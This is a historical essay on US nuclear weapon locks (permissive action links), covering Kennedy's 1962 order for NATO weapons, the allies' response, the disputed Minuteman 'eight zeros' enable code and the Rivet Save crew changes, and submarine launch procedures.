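Kennedy already had some leverage over the services by then, because for a year he had been holding back a further dispersal of nuclear weapons that they wanted. Eisenhower had authorized it on 16 January 1961, four days before leaving office. According to the Department of Defense history, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Kennedy on 7 February that the commission would hold off to give him time to review the plan. The commission doubted that more weapons should be sent abroad, particularly to Western Europe, and thought that moving them from its own storage sites to military ones was eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested.

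Gilpatric wrote in April that weapons for American forces should go ahead, but that weapons for allied forces should wait until the administration had finished studying NATO. He also denied that military custody eroded civilian control. Kennedy adopted Gilpatric's division on 20 May 1961, approving the plan on condition that no additional weapons went to support allied forces. He asked to see the results of the strategy studies before dispersals to those forces resumed. He also wanted a substantial reserve to stay in the national storage sites, and the commission and the Pentagon argued for another month over whose sites counted as national.

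The National Security Archive connects the halt more closely to the locks. In its account, Kennedy and Bundy worried about the security of the weapons going to allies and stopped the dispersals until plans to install locks were under way. The halt may have depended on both the strategy review and the locks, which were parts of one effort to regain control over weapons in Europe.

Either way, the halt gave the armed forces a reason to accept locks. They had been able to refuse them and still equip allied units, but now the allied squadrons and batteries in Norstad's plans would get no new weapons until the president was satisfied about security. Garwin's Air Force commander, who saw the lock as a way to deploy more widely, reasoned this way. But he is one unnamed officer in a memoir written half a century later, so the effect on the Chiefs has to be inferred from the timing.

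On 6 June 1962, eight days after Wiesner's memorandum, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. He chose Alternative V, the widest option, under which the United States would buy locks for all nuclear weapons already dispersed to NATO commands or sent there later, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He told the Atomic Energy Commission to do urgent research on more advanced devices. McNamara was to submit a schedule for installing the first locks, after consulting the State Department about the political problem of having some weapons with American forces and others with allies. This gave the department the voice in such questions that Pender had requested the previous July.

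The order included weapons held by American forces, which the Joint Committee's legal complaint did not require, since nobody doubted that those forces could lawfully possess American weapons. By including them, Kennedy accepted Stern and Pender's view that a frightened or mistaken American commander was also a danger. But he only partly acted on that view, as the order covered only weapons for NATO commands and contained no instruction about who would hold the codes.

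## Fitting the locks in Europe and the allies' response, 1962 to the 1980s

After arguing for a year that the weapons in Europe needed no locks, the Joint Chiefs had to propose when each kind would get one. They sent McNamara a schedule on 11 August 1962. In September their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, gave Bundy the text of a staff briefing on it. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962) says that McNamara had almost finished his review and that installation would begin around October. The conversion was therefore not complete by September 1962, despite a common claim that it was. The briefers twice wrote of "possible" installation, which was strictly accurate because Kennedy had committed the government to buying locks but still had to approve the schedule himself.

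Fitting the locks was hard partly because the weapons varied so much. The US Army in Europe had eleven battalions of eight-inch howitzers, eight battalions of Corporal missiles, and ten engineer battalions that could set nuclear demolition charges. The US Air Force kept 45 nuclear-capable fighter-bombers on alert, and allied air forces had 311 aircraft in strike squadrons, NATO's term for squadrons with a nuclear role. A switch designed to fit inside a bomb would not work in an artillery shell. After two Sandia technicians joined a military survey of NATO's weapons, the laboratory developed a new device in six weeks and demonstrated it at a headquarters. Censors have removed the passage explaining its use.

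Even the smallest of Wiesner's programs had covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, with completion due in June 1963. The United States withdrew the Jupiters that spring, after the Cuban missile crisis, so the missiles due to receive locks first left Europe before that deadline. It is unclear whether any had received locks by then.

On 22 March 1963, nine months after Kennedy's order, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program a rating that normally brings first claim on scarce parts and factory time. The program may have fallen behind, or Kennedy may only have wanted it to move faster than ordinary procurement allowed. The procedures also took time. On 13 November, seventeen months after ordering the hardware, Kennedy (1963) approved a process for drawing up nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the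 procedures for the locks.

The schedule changed again the following summer. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), dated 22 July, confirmed that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission would take charge of installation. A modified schedule attached to the letter listed the requirements for each weapon in 1964, 1965 and 1966. Wiesner had expected even the largest program to finish in August 1964, so the work would take at least a year longer than he had told Kennedy. Some of the extra work may have been for new weapons, since the order also covered weapons the United States had not yet sent.

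The Davy Crockett, the small front-line rocket for which Wiesner had proposed no hardware, may never have had a lock. The army retired it around 1971. A portable demolition charge that used a version of the same warhead did get a mechanical combination lock, so small size did not rule one out. But a crew fighting at the front could not use a locked weapon if it never received the combination, and engineers could do little about that.

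### Lemnitzer and the Joint Committee

On 18 September 1962, Lemnitzer went before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had helped start the program. Kennedy had just chosen him to succeed Norstad as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, so he would soon have to fight with locked weapons if war came. The committee's transcript, *Executive Session* (1962), shows Lemnitzer and the congressmen agreeing that not every weapon should have a lock.

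Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. For weapons only in American custody, he worried about installing locks too quickly or "at all". He feared that a device the Pentagon had rushed into service could in effect disarm American forces. He said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to find their weapons unusable because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

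Holifield, the chairman, was glad to hear it. He had wanted locks as protection against spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments or strong communist movements, and against what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". He thought locks might cause needless delay on weapons that were aboard American ships or completely in American hands. He told Lemnitzer that the government had gone further than the committee anticipated. Yet the committee's own report had called for locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The members may have changed their minds since then, or they may not have been thinking of American units when they wrote the report.

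The committee also wanted experience with some locked weapons before the government locked them all, which was reasonable because the equipment was still in development. The communications problem was also real. At one base, the committee had found that the Americans relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer said improvements would be working before the end of the year.

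But as Wiesner had argued, a unit that has lost contact with every headquarters has no order to fire either, so an unlocked weapon helps only if the commander may fire without an order. There are intermediate cases. For example, a headquarters might authorize an initial strike and send the codes for it, then be destroyed before it could release the rest of the weapons. Lemnitzer did not explain whether he had such cases in mind or wanted commanders to be able to act alone.

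Holifield also attacked the administration's principle of uniformity, under which American and allied forces were to follow the same nuclear rules. As an example, he said that after Washington decided not to assign two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) to allied squadrons on quick reaction alert, it took them away from American alert squadrons as well. Lemnitzer agreed that uniformity had never been a main principle of NATO, since otherwise the alliance would have fifteen strategic air forces. Neither man discussed the political use of uniformity for the locks. Italian or German officers would have had little reason to call the lock an insult if nearby American squadrons had it too.

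The opposition did not stop the program. The Atomic Energy Commission got its money, and American units eventually had locked bombs, missiles, shells and demolition charges. But the alliance between the Chiefs and the committee shows how narrow the support for Kennedy's wider choice was. Although almost everyone in Washington could agree on locks to keep foreigners from using the weapons, far fewer thought that American commanders needed them.

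### Getting the code to the weapon

Most information about who held the codes in Europe, and at what level, is still secret. The Pentagon's preparations in 1962 show the route a release message would take. McNamara ordered a study of communications from each nuclear weapon site, up through its chain of command, to the headquarters of the US commander in Europe. That commander also had to send simulated release messages to the sites without warning, through the normal channels, and report how well the messages got through. Lemnitzer expected results by 1 October.

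A code would have had to travel the same way unless an officer closer to the weapon already held it. When installation was due to begin, the Pentagon was still measuring how reliable that route was.

At the weapon itself, the later mechanical locks that two custodians opened together had five-digit combinations. Each custodian could know the middle digit and two of the others. Either one would then have had only a hundred combinations to try, so the arrangement also depended on guards and the two-person rule.

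### How NATO would have released a weapon

Sending a code would have been the last step in a much longer process. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's plans for deciding on nuclear use, describes how front-line commanders would probably make the first request and NATO's major commanders would then seek political approval. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member sat, was the obvious place to discuss a request. After France left the integrated military command in 1966, the Defence Planning Committee took over most of that role. The US president still had to authorize the use of any American weapon.

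NATO deliberately kept the details vague. Every ally wanted a say, but requiring unanimous consent would have given each of the fifteen members a veto. If, for example, each government had a 95 percent chance of being reachable and agreeing in time, independently of the others, all fifteen would agree only 46 percent of the time.

In February 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed getting around this in a planned NATO missile force by having five members decide by majority vote in wartime. With the same odds, a majority would approve more than 99 percent of the time. But the three members without nuclear weapons could then outvote the United States and Britain, and it is hard to imagine a president accepting that.

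In 1962, the United States promised only to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world if time permitted. It told the allies that it would not consult them in some cases, such as a large surprise attack, and they accepted this. Some governments were wary of having a say. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if the public learned that Denmark could influence the decision, people would press the government hard to refuse.

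Once the weapons had locks, confusion or deadlock among the allies would leave them unusable unless somebody nearby had the code.

By the 1980s, commanders were pressing for control over an earlier step, the movement of warheads out of storage. Daniel Charles describes the dispute in the Federation of American Scientists' *Facing Up to First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 1985 that it was vital to disperse the weapons well before a Soviet attack, because the enemy would then face many hundreds of targets instead of a handful. The Pentagon required units to be able to collect their warheads within two hours and was trying to shorten that time.

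Governments were much less keen on early dispersal. Soviet forces trained to strike first if they saw NATO preparing its nuclear weapons, and they might have interpreted trucks leaving the storage sites as such preparation. NATO had never publicly specified who could order dispersal, and its large WINTEX exercises rehearsed the approval of nuclear use but spent little time on dispersal. In 1983 General Bernard Rogers, then supreme commander in Europe, reportedly asked defense ministers to approve standing plans for early dispersal. Some objected strongly, and the proposal went no further.

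Charles relied on unnamed NATO officials for the Rogers episode, but it fits the exercises' neglect of the subject. The episode also shows a limit of the locks. Kennedy's administration had counted on them to make widely scattered weapons safer, and they could stop a unit in a forest from firing without permission. But an observer could not tell whether the weapons inside the trucks were locked, so the locks did not change how the trucks looked to the Soviet Union.

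### Allied governments and allied forces

Most allied nuclear forces worked under a dual-key arrangement, in which both the United States and the host country had to act before anyone could use a weapon. The ally owned the aircraft or missile, and the Americans kept the warhead. Washington also applied this kind of control to some American units. The Department of Defense notes that in January 1969 the National Guard was running more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States. Because Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees, a separate detachment had to control access to the arming plugs of their Nike Hercules missiles.

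In practice, American control of the weapons assigned to allies was sometimes weak. Kennedy wondered whether it "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. Holifield told Lemnitzer that American possession of the bombs on allied alert aircraft was a "fiction", and that Congress should consider changing the law if military needs had made it obsolete. He also reported that a recent inspection had found much better security, with more careful selection of American custodians and checks on their emotional stability. These improvements came from better management, before installation of the locks was due to begin.

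The host governments had at first asked for little. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, West Germany and Italy raised no objections to American nuclear weapons on their soil in the 1950s and did not ask when or how the United States might use them. Turkey was eager. WMD Junction's *Turkey and the Backpack Bombs* describes how Turkey's foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu, pressed the Americans in September 1959 to finish an agreement before he left for the United Nations. Six days later Turkey accepted the American draft without changes, even though it required American authorization for any use of the weapons.

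The Italian government came to seek "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on Italian territory. Under dual key, Italy could already refuse to fire the weapons that its own forces would deliver, but this demand would also have covered weapons for American units in Italy. American diplomats had instructions to make no commitment if the Italians asked for a separate understanding based on the terms for Italy's Jupiter missiles.

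Wohlstetter's idea of a separate code for each host country could have given Italy what it wanted. But neither Wiesner's five alternatives nor Kennedy's order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), included a host code. Such a code would have turned a right to be consulted into a physical veto, which the United States was unwilling to grant. It would also have given an attacker a second set of code holders to kill. The locks that Kennedy bought therefore let Washington stop an Italian crew from firing, but gave Rome no new way to stop an American crew.

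Allied governments seem to have objected more to losing the weapons than to having them locked. When the United States withdrew the Jupiters, Italy's defense minister, Giulio Andreotti, generally accepted the decision but called it a "graphic step backward" for his country's part in nuclear deterrence. Turkey asked for full Turkish crews on the Polaris submarines that were to replace the missiles. According to Portside, American negotiators refused and offered earlier delivery of fighter-bombers instead. Both governments had seen the missiles as a sign of their standing in the alliance, and locking an American warhead did not remove that sign.

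Washington did not trust all allies equally. Holifield thought West Germany more stable than France, where gunmen had recently fired bullets into President Charles de Gaulle's car, and he feared chaos if de Gaulle died. Members of the Joint Committee also worried about Turkey. The National Security Archive quotes a claim that Turkey had been so unstable that Norstad twice almost ordered all the weapons removed, though Norstad later denied it.

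These exchanges were between politicians, diplomats and American officers. They do not show whether Italian, Turkish, Greek or German units resisted or welcomed the locks, and a government's easy acceptance is poor evidence of what its pilots and gunners thought. Allied officers did have less to lose than American ones. An American already held the arming plug or guarded the bomb, so a lock took away no power that allied officers were supposed to have. Kennedy's halt to new weapons for allied forces also gave any allied air force that wanted its share good reason to tolerate the locks, although this is an inference from its position.

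### Replacing the first locks

Writers often repeat that half the missiles in Europe still had mechanical locks twenty years after Kennedy's order. The claim usually goes back to a 1987 study of the locks by Feaver and Peter Stein, and refers to 1981. Some retellings refer to warheads in Europe and others to all American nuclear weapons. Some also say "four-digit" instead of "mechanical", which would also include electromechanical locks.

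The word "missiles" is certainly misleading, because by the early 1980s most of the weapons with mechanical locks were of other kinds.

| Lock | Weapons that had it in the early 1980s |
|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Demolition charges, older artillery shells, Honest John rockets, Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | Pershing missiles |
| Category B | B28, B43 and early B61 bombs |
| Category D | Later B61 bombs, Lance missiles, newer artillery shells |

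The first row includes much of the older battlefield arsenal, so a figure of about half is plausible for warheads. The exact share still depends on the 1987 study, because a list of weapon types doesn't give the number of each.

In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that several kinds of tactical nuclear weapon still had no PAL. Fitting the locks took about two more years. Some of these weapons may have been outside NATO, where the order did not apply.

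The date may be connected to the Cyprus crisis that summer, when Greece and Turkey, both allies with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a Department of Defense official history, Greece pulled its forces out of NATO's military structure because Washington would not push Turkey to leave the island. Congress then suspended military aid to Turkey, which responded by shutting American intelligence facilities.

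The crisis revived fears about the weapons in Turkey. In mid-1975, as the Turks were closing American bases, President Gerald Ford discussed the matter with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Brown said the Turks had been behaving "responsibly". Part of the discussion remains classified. But neither the Pentagon's history of the crisis nor the National Security Archive's account of that meeting connects the crisis to new locks. The crisis may have made Schlesinger's campaign more urgent, but this evidence does not show that it caused the replacement of the early locks.

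Changes in the weapons themselves are a better-supported explanation. Engineers designed the Category D lock for the Lance missile, and its six separate codes suited war plans that called for releasing weapons in batches. They then used the same lock in new bombs and shells. Many of the old locks left service with the old weapons. By 1986, for example, the United States was planning to withdraw the nuclear anti-aircraft weapons from some three dozen storage sites in West Germany. The last of the mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed in 1962 as an interim measure, reportedly left service in 1987.

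## Minuteman missiles and the code of eight zeros

Kennedy's order for NATO weapons did not cover the Minuteman, although popular accounts often trace the missile's lock to that order. The Air Force began putting this long-range missile on alert in American silos in October 1962. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, eventually had 1,000 of them. A crew had to unlock, or "enable", the missiles before they would accept a launch command. Until 1977, however, the crew had everything it needed to do this inside the launch center, and a former launch officer says the code on the panel was eight zeros.

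### How a crew launched its missiles

Each two-officer crew worked underground and looked after ten of the fifty missiles in its squadron. A launch order would reach the crew by radio. According to the National Park Service, both officers would then check the message against authentication codes, or "cookies", from a locked box. If they agreed the order was genuine, they would open a padlocked red box, take out two launch keys and buckle themselves into their seats. The commander would count down, the deputy would flip an arming switch for each missile, and the two officers would turn their keys together.

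The controls were not the same everywhere. Blair (2015), the former launch officer, quotes a 1973 manual that describes how a crew enabled its missiles from a panel with eight small numbered wheels. When one officer turned a switch on this panel 45 degrees to the right, the panel passed a code to a second panel, which sent the enable command to the missiles. Turning the keys would not launch a missile that had not received this command.

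A crew voted to launch by turning its keys. Launching required votes from two crews, but one crew could also launch the missiles by itself after a delay. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) explains that a single vote started a timer of at least thirty minutes. When it ran out, all fifty missiles would launch unless another crew had vetoed the vote. One crew could therefore retaliate even after an attack had destroyed the other four.

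In 1977 Strategic Air Command changed the step in the middle.

| Step | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order arrives | Both officers check that it is genuine | The same, but the order also carries an unlock code |
| Code wheels on the enable panel | Already at 00000000, and the crew leaves them there | The crew dials in the unlock code from the order |
| Enable switch | The missiles will now accept a launch command | The missiles will accept a launch command only if the code is right |
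| Launch keys | Both officers turn their keys | The same |
| Second vote | Another crew votes, or the timer runs out without a veto | The same |

The later procedure is still in use. *Death from below* (2025) describes its reporter trying it in a simulator at a Wyoming missile base, where unlock codes had to be received before anyone could turn a key.

Before 1977 the safeguards against an unauthorized launch depended mostly on other people. The two keys and the two-person rule stopped an officer from acting alone. Four officers in two centers could launch without delay, but a disloyal crew of two could succeed only if the squadron's other eight officers did nothing for half an hour. An Air Force film, described in CriticalPast's *Missile launch crews Minutemen missile reliability program tight security*, shows that crews elsewhere would learn of a launch attempt and could switch on a system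 to inhibit it. The film also shows guards checking identity cards and a program for judging the reliability of personnel. The authentication codes helped a loyal crew recognize a false order, but they could not physically stop a crew from launching without an order.

Burkeman (2004) wrote in *Cold comfort for the Russians* that Blair and one friend could have fired up to fifty missiles had they wished. This would have worked only if all the other crews had let the timer run out. Blair (2008) argued in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* that this was not far-fetched, because confusion, negligence or uncertainty about whether an order was valid might keep the other crews from vetoing. He may be right about a crisis, but on an ordinary day the eight officers in the other crews would have had no launch order and so a clear reason to veto.

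### Blair's claim and the Air Force's denial

Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*). Thirty years later he asked Robert McNamara, the former secretary of defense, about the locks on the missiles. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential to central control. Blair then told him that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set them all to zeros, and that everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said. "Who the hell authorized that?"

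In Blair's account, the command did this quietly to get around the safeguard. It worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. The launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero.

The story spread widely only in 2013, and it gained details in the retelling. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) reported that the command reset the code on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left, but Blair's column gives neither detail. Fifty missiles made up one squadron out of a force of 1,000. No Minuteman was on alert before October 1962, so the zeros could have lasted fifteen years at most, not the 20 in Gizmodo's title.

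The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* quotes the Air Force's January 2014 answer that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" Minuteman missiles. According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the Air Force also explained that a launch takes two separate processes, one to enable the missile and another to command its launch from two centers, and that the centers do not store the codes.

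Blair called this misleading. His 2015 reply quotes the Air Force's 1973 manual as saying that "under normal conditions" the code wheels would be at 00000000, and it reproduces a picture of the panel with all eight wheels at zero. The zeros were therefore an official setting. The manual was also unclassified, which casts some doubt on the idea that the command was hiding the setting from its civilian superiors, although the manual dates from five years after McNamara left office.

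The launch checklist in the same manual makes it very unlikely that "under normal conditions" described only a panel at rest, with a real code to follow in wartime. In the fifth step, an officer moves the switch to "enable", and no step calls for entering a different number first, so a crew following the checklist would have launched with the wheels at zero.

The March 1978 manual gives the panel a different resting position and adds a step in which an officer inserts an unlock code. Blair says this is the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962. But the designations on the covers are for different missiles, the Minuteman II in 1973 and the Minuteman III in 1978, so the two manuals alone might show a difference between models rather than a change over time.

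Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 removes most of that doubt. Written in 1978, long before the dispute over the zeros, it records that the command needed to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the center. From then on, the code would arrive in the launch order. The history does not give the number on the wheels, but it establishes that crews had previously been able to launch without receiving anything from outside.

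Blair's evidence is very good for the early 1970s but much thinner for the 1960s, because he was not yet in the service and quotes no page from those years that shows the wheels. The conversation with McNamara and the command's motive also rest on his word. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted by Commonplace Facts, considers Blair right about the larger history, in which Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use. Lewis's view supports the motive but does not show who chose the zeros or when.

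### What each side meant by "code"

The Air Force's denial and the 1973 manual can both be accurate, because several things in a launch center were called a "code". One was the number set on the wheels. Another was the signal the panel transmitted when an officer turned the switch, which the manual calls a "secure code". If the equipment stored this second code electronically, the zeros on the wheels were only the setting that released it, and the missiles themselves never received eight zeros. The Air Force's statement to Congress would then be technically defensible.

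The command's history fits this reading fairly well, since it is hard to see how anyone could remove a code of eight zeros from a room where people already knew it. But neither side has published a description of the circuit, so the reading remains a guess. Even if it is correct, it does not help the Air Force's case much, because two officers who could release a secure code by turning a switch did not need anyone's permission, whatever the digits were.

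The Air Force's other statement, that launch centers do not store the codes, has been true since 1977. Blair complains that the Air Force told Congress this was the procedure in the 1970s and later decades without mentioning that it had changed the hardware in 1977. The Air Force illustrated its answer with a picture of the newer panel. Blair has the stronger argument here, because the committee was asking about the years before the change.

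Sources also disagree about whether the lock was a PAL. Bellovin (2004), in *Re: "The secret code is 00000000"*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, objected that Blair had confused a PAL with a use control on the missile. The enable panel would not have protected a warhead that someone had removed from a Minuteman. Blair told Burkeman that there was no confusion. The Defense Department's definition, as Commonplace Facts quotes it, is broad enough to include devices attached to a weapon system that prevent launching, so Blair could call the panel a PAL. Bellovin is right in the narrower sense of a PAL as a lock on the warhead itself, because the zeros were on a use control for the missile.

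Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, because he thought PALs were meant for weapons that an enemy or an ally might capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That view is overstated even for Europe, where Kennedy had also ordered locks on weapons held by American forces. It is even less accurate for the Minuteman, because the people who proposed its enable switch were worried about the launch officers.

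### Who wanted the lock

McNamara told Blair that he was responsible for the locks, and Blair told Burkeman that McNamara had "basically forced" them on senior commanders. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a letter from a retired admiral named Holland, instead attributes the locks to the Air Force. Holland wrote that the Air Force planned to use two-man crews for the Minuteman, rather than the four-man crews of the older Titan missile, and chose to add locks to compensate for the smaller crews. He understood that it did so without outside consultation or pressure.

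Documents from 1961 do not support Holland. On 14 July, McNamara sent the secretary of the Air Force a memorandum on the Minuteman's flexibility and safety. Twelve days later, the Air Force set terms of reference for a study group under James Fletcher, an industry executive. Most of its members came from outside the armed services, from institutions including Harvard, Bell Telephone Laboratories, RAND and the CIA. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) presented the group's findings and recommended a separate "launch enable system".

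Fletcher's group found that the launch officers were the hardest part of the system to predict. These responsible professionals had to wait for an order to turn a switch, and they might see this as a poor assignment in which "the well done job is doing nothing". The group also distrusted calculations that treated each person's behavior as independent, because aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tended to come in bursts. A mistake with bombers might involve one aircraft at a time, but a mistake with Minuteman could launch fifty missiles at once.

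The group considered posting a guardian at every silo around the clock, who would connect the missile's firing circuits only when a valid order arrived. The Air Force's missile developers replied that manning 600 silos would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. The group compromised on remote switches in the launch centers. It acknowledged that this put the enable switches in the same room as the launch officers, which posting guardians would have avoided.

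The proposed design included an optional secret, a four-letter word set on four dials, which could block access to the switches until the wing commander or Strategic Air Command released it. The panel that Blair used had eight digits, so engineers evidently changed the design later. Because everyone knew its code, the panel gave about the same protection as the 1961 system without the word. It put another step between an electrical fault and a launch, but it did not stop the crew from launching.

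The designers also favored readiness over control. If the link between a center and a missile failed, the missile would become enabled. If it had locked instead, a single explosion near the center could have left ten missiles unusable.

The Air Force required the missiles to launch within two minutes of the alert signal. The recommended system was the slowest of those Fletcher's group compared, because a crew had to open a safe and set the switches before launching. The group did not think the delay was serious, but Strategic Air Command did, if Blair is right about its motive.

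Correspondence in the study's files suggests that the first military complaints were about timing. The Air Force wanted its first missile ready by July 1962, and its developers were reluctant to recommend changes that might delay it. In December 1961 and January 1962, Strategic Air Command sent messages about the effect of the Fletcher changes on the program and the schedule. It is unclear from the messages' titles whether the command objected to the switch itself. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, also wrote to the secretary of the Air Force about Minuteman safety that December, so civilian pressure continued after the study ended.

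McNamara's recollection is also doubtful. On 10 August 1963, ten months after the first Minutemen went on alert, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on PALs for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. McNamara therefore cannot have settled the matter when the missile entered service. He may have approved coded locks later in the 1960s, or, at 87, he may have misremembered the enable switches as having a secret code.

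Most likely, McNamara's office asked for better safeguards, outside scientists and Air Force contractors designed a switch that could take a code, and the Air Force accepted it, so each side deserves part of the credit. The 1963 deferral also makes possible a more mundane explanation of the zeros than Blair's. If nobody had yet decided to issue secret codes, the panel may simply have been set to zero until they were issued. The command would still be at fault for leaving the panel that way until 1977, but for neglecting a safeguard rather than sabotaging it.

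### Coded controls on bombers

Strategic Air Command accepted central control over its bombers well before it accepted a binding code for its missiles. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how the command put more and more bombers on fifteen-minute alert in the late 1950s and set up "positive control" for those in the air. Bombers could take off on warning, but they had to turn back unless they received an order to attack. The force could therefore react faster, because a commander could launch bombers early without starting a war. A Minuteman cannot turn back after launch, so a lock on it offered the command no such advantage.

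Horace Wade, the general who had worried about Thomas Power's stability, also used the phrase "positive control". Offgrid's *Nuclear Knowledge* quotes him as saying that the force was in Power's hands "before we had real positive control", and inserts an explanation that he meant PALs. Given how the command used the phrase, he more probably meant the system for bombers, or central control in general.

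The bombers also had coded controls, as Stern had told Acheson in 1961. Blair describes a later arrangement with two locks. While a bomb was in storage on a base, its PAL was locked so that a thief could not have used it. When crews loaded the bomb onto an alert aircraft, they set the PAL to zeros and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay.

If Blair's description is right, setting a lock's code to zeros was an ordinary way for the command to disable it. This did limited harm on a bomber, because the crew still had to get past the cockpit switch before it could attack. The Minuteman had no other coded lock.

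### Rivet Save

The lock on the Minuteman began to restrict its crews because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews. The two-person rule required two officers to be awake at the controls at all times. Anderson and Barnett describe the resulting schedule in *An Analysis of the Effects of the Rivet Save Modification*. A crew usually spent twelve hours underground, rested above ground for twelve hours while another crew took over, then returned for twelve more. It did this about five times a month, for a total of 120 hours on duty underground.

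In July 1977 a program named Rivet Save changed the rules to let one officer sleep in the launch center while the other kept watch. Crews could now work 24-hour shifts underground up to eight times a month, for a total of 192 hours. Staffing one center for a thirty-day month takes 720 hours, which had required six crews at 120 hours each and now required slightly fewer than four at 192. Not every crew would have served the maximum, and the actual cut was about one-third. Anderson and Barnett, both Air Force captains, call this reduction the most significant benefit of the change. The Air Force had always had trouble recruiting people for the job.

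A sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague, so the command had to replace the protection it was giving up. It put tamperproof seals on the critical controls, which would reveal afterward whether someone had touched them. It also removed the enable code from the launch center and fitted panels that needed a code from the launch order. According to the official history that Blair quotes, the changes were meant to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept.

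Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. If so, there were times when no second crew member was awake and no secret code protected the missiles. He cites no document for this, but the claim is plausible.

The Air Force has also said that the new schedule was meant to reduce fatigue. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Missile Combat Crews* explains that the earlier tours of 36 to 40 hours had proved very tiring. Evidence from the time puts more weight on the savings. Storm and Gray (1978), in *Minuteman Missile Crew Fatigue and 24-Hour Alerts*, note the "considerable manpower savings" and explain that the command had asked them to make sure the new tours did no harm. They followed twelve crews at a base in Montana in July 1977. The officers slept for an average of 5.9 hours during a tour, usually in two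 or three short stretches, and were moderately but never severely tired when they came off duty. Three-quarters preferred the new schedule. Some of the others thought that a crew worked better when both members were awake.

Blair contributed to the debate before the change, though probably not decisively. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he wrote to the service and then worked through members of Congress, warning that terrorists might seize a launch center. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article urging the Air Force to activate the locks. In a 2004 column, Blair mentioned the article and then wrote that the locks were activated the same year, and Bellovin inferred that officials had responded quickly to the article. But the command had to design, buy and install new panels for about a hundred launch centers, which it could hardly have done in a few months. By 2015 Blair himself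 attributed the change to a wish to save money on crews.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Strategic Air Command had changed its mind about the danger of a disloyal crew. By its own later description of the launch centers, it had tolerated that danger while it relied on two alert officers to guard against it. It paid for a working lock when the lock could replace hundreds of officers.

The command also kept the code within the armed forces. In his 2008 letter, Blair writes that military commanders hold all the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock the missiles. He writes that these codes are spread widely among headquarters so that a decapitation strike cannot prevent retaliation. He thinks fear of such a strike had also led the command to bypass the lock. After 1977 a Minuteman crew could no longer launch without a message from higher command, but a commander who held the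 codes could still send one.

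## The US Navy's missile submarines, 1960 to 1997

The crews of American missile submarines kept the physical ability to launch on their own for twenty years after Minuteman crews lost it in 1977. The Navy sent its first missile submarine on patrol in November 1960, but it was 1 October 1997 before it finished fitting a control that made a launch depend on something sent from outside the boat.

The Navy had less reason than the other services to accept a lock. In Europe, locks kept allied pilots and thieves from using American weapons, and an officer could support them on those grounds without doubting his own men. A submerged submarine carries no foreign custodians and thieves are unlikely to board it, so a lock could stop only the American sailors inside. The Navy also had little to gain. Working locks let the Air Force run its Minuteman launch centers with fewer officers, but a submarine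 needs its crew to operate the boat, with or without locks on the missiles.

### How a crew fired its missiles

John Weinstein, a civilian on the Navy's staff, described the procedure around 1988 in the *Submarine Review*, the journal of the Naval Submarine League. He drew on two unclassified Navy memos from 1984 and 1986.

A launch order from the president, or from a successor if the president was dead or incapacitated, would reach the boat by radio. A two-person team would check that the order was genuine, while the captain and the executive officer (the second in command) each checked it independently. The team would also work out which missiles the order released, and the captain and executive officer would verify the answer. The captain and the weapons officer would then confirm that the fire control system had assigned the right targets. To go ahead, the crew needed separate authorizations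 from the captain and the executive officer, both in a prescribed form. The captain could stop the launch at any point.

The Navy divided the keys so that no one person could complete the firing circuit.

| What the key controlled | Who could get it |
|---|---|
| Missile fire control system | A two-person team |
| Missile launchers | The captain only |
| Firing | The weapons officer only |

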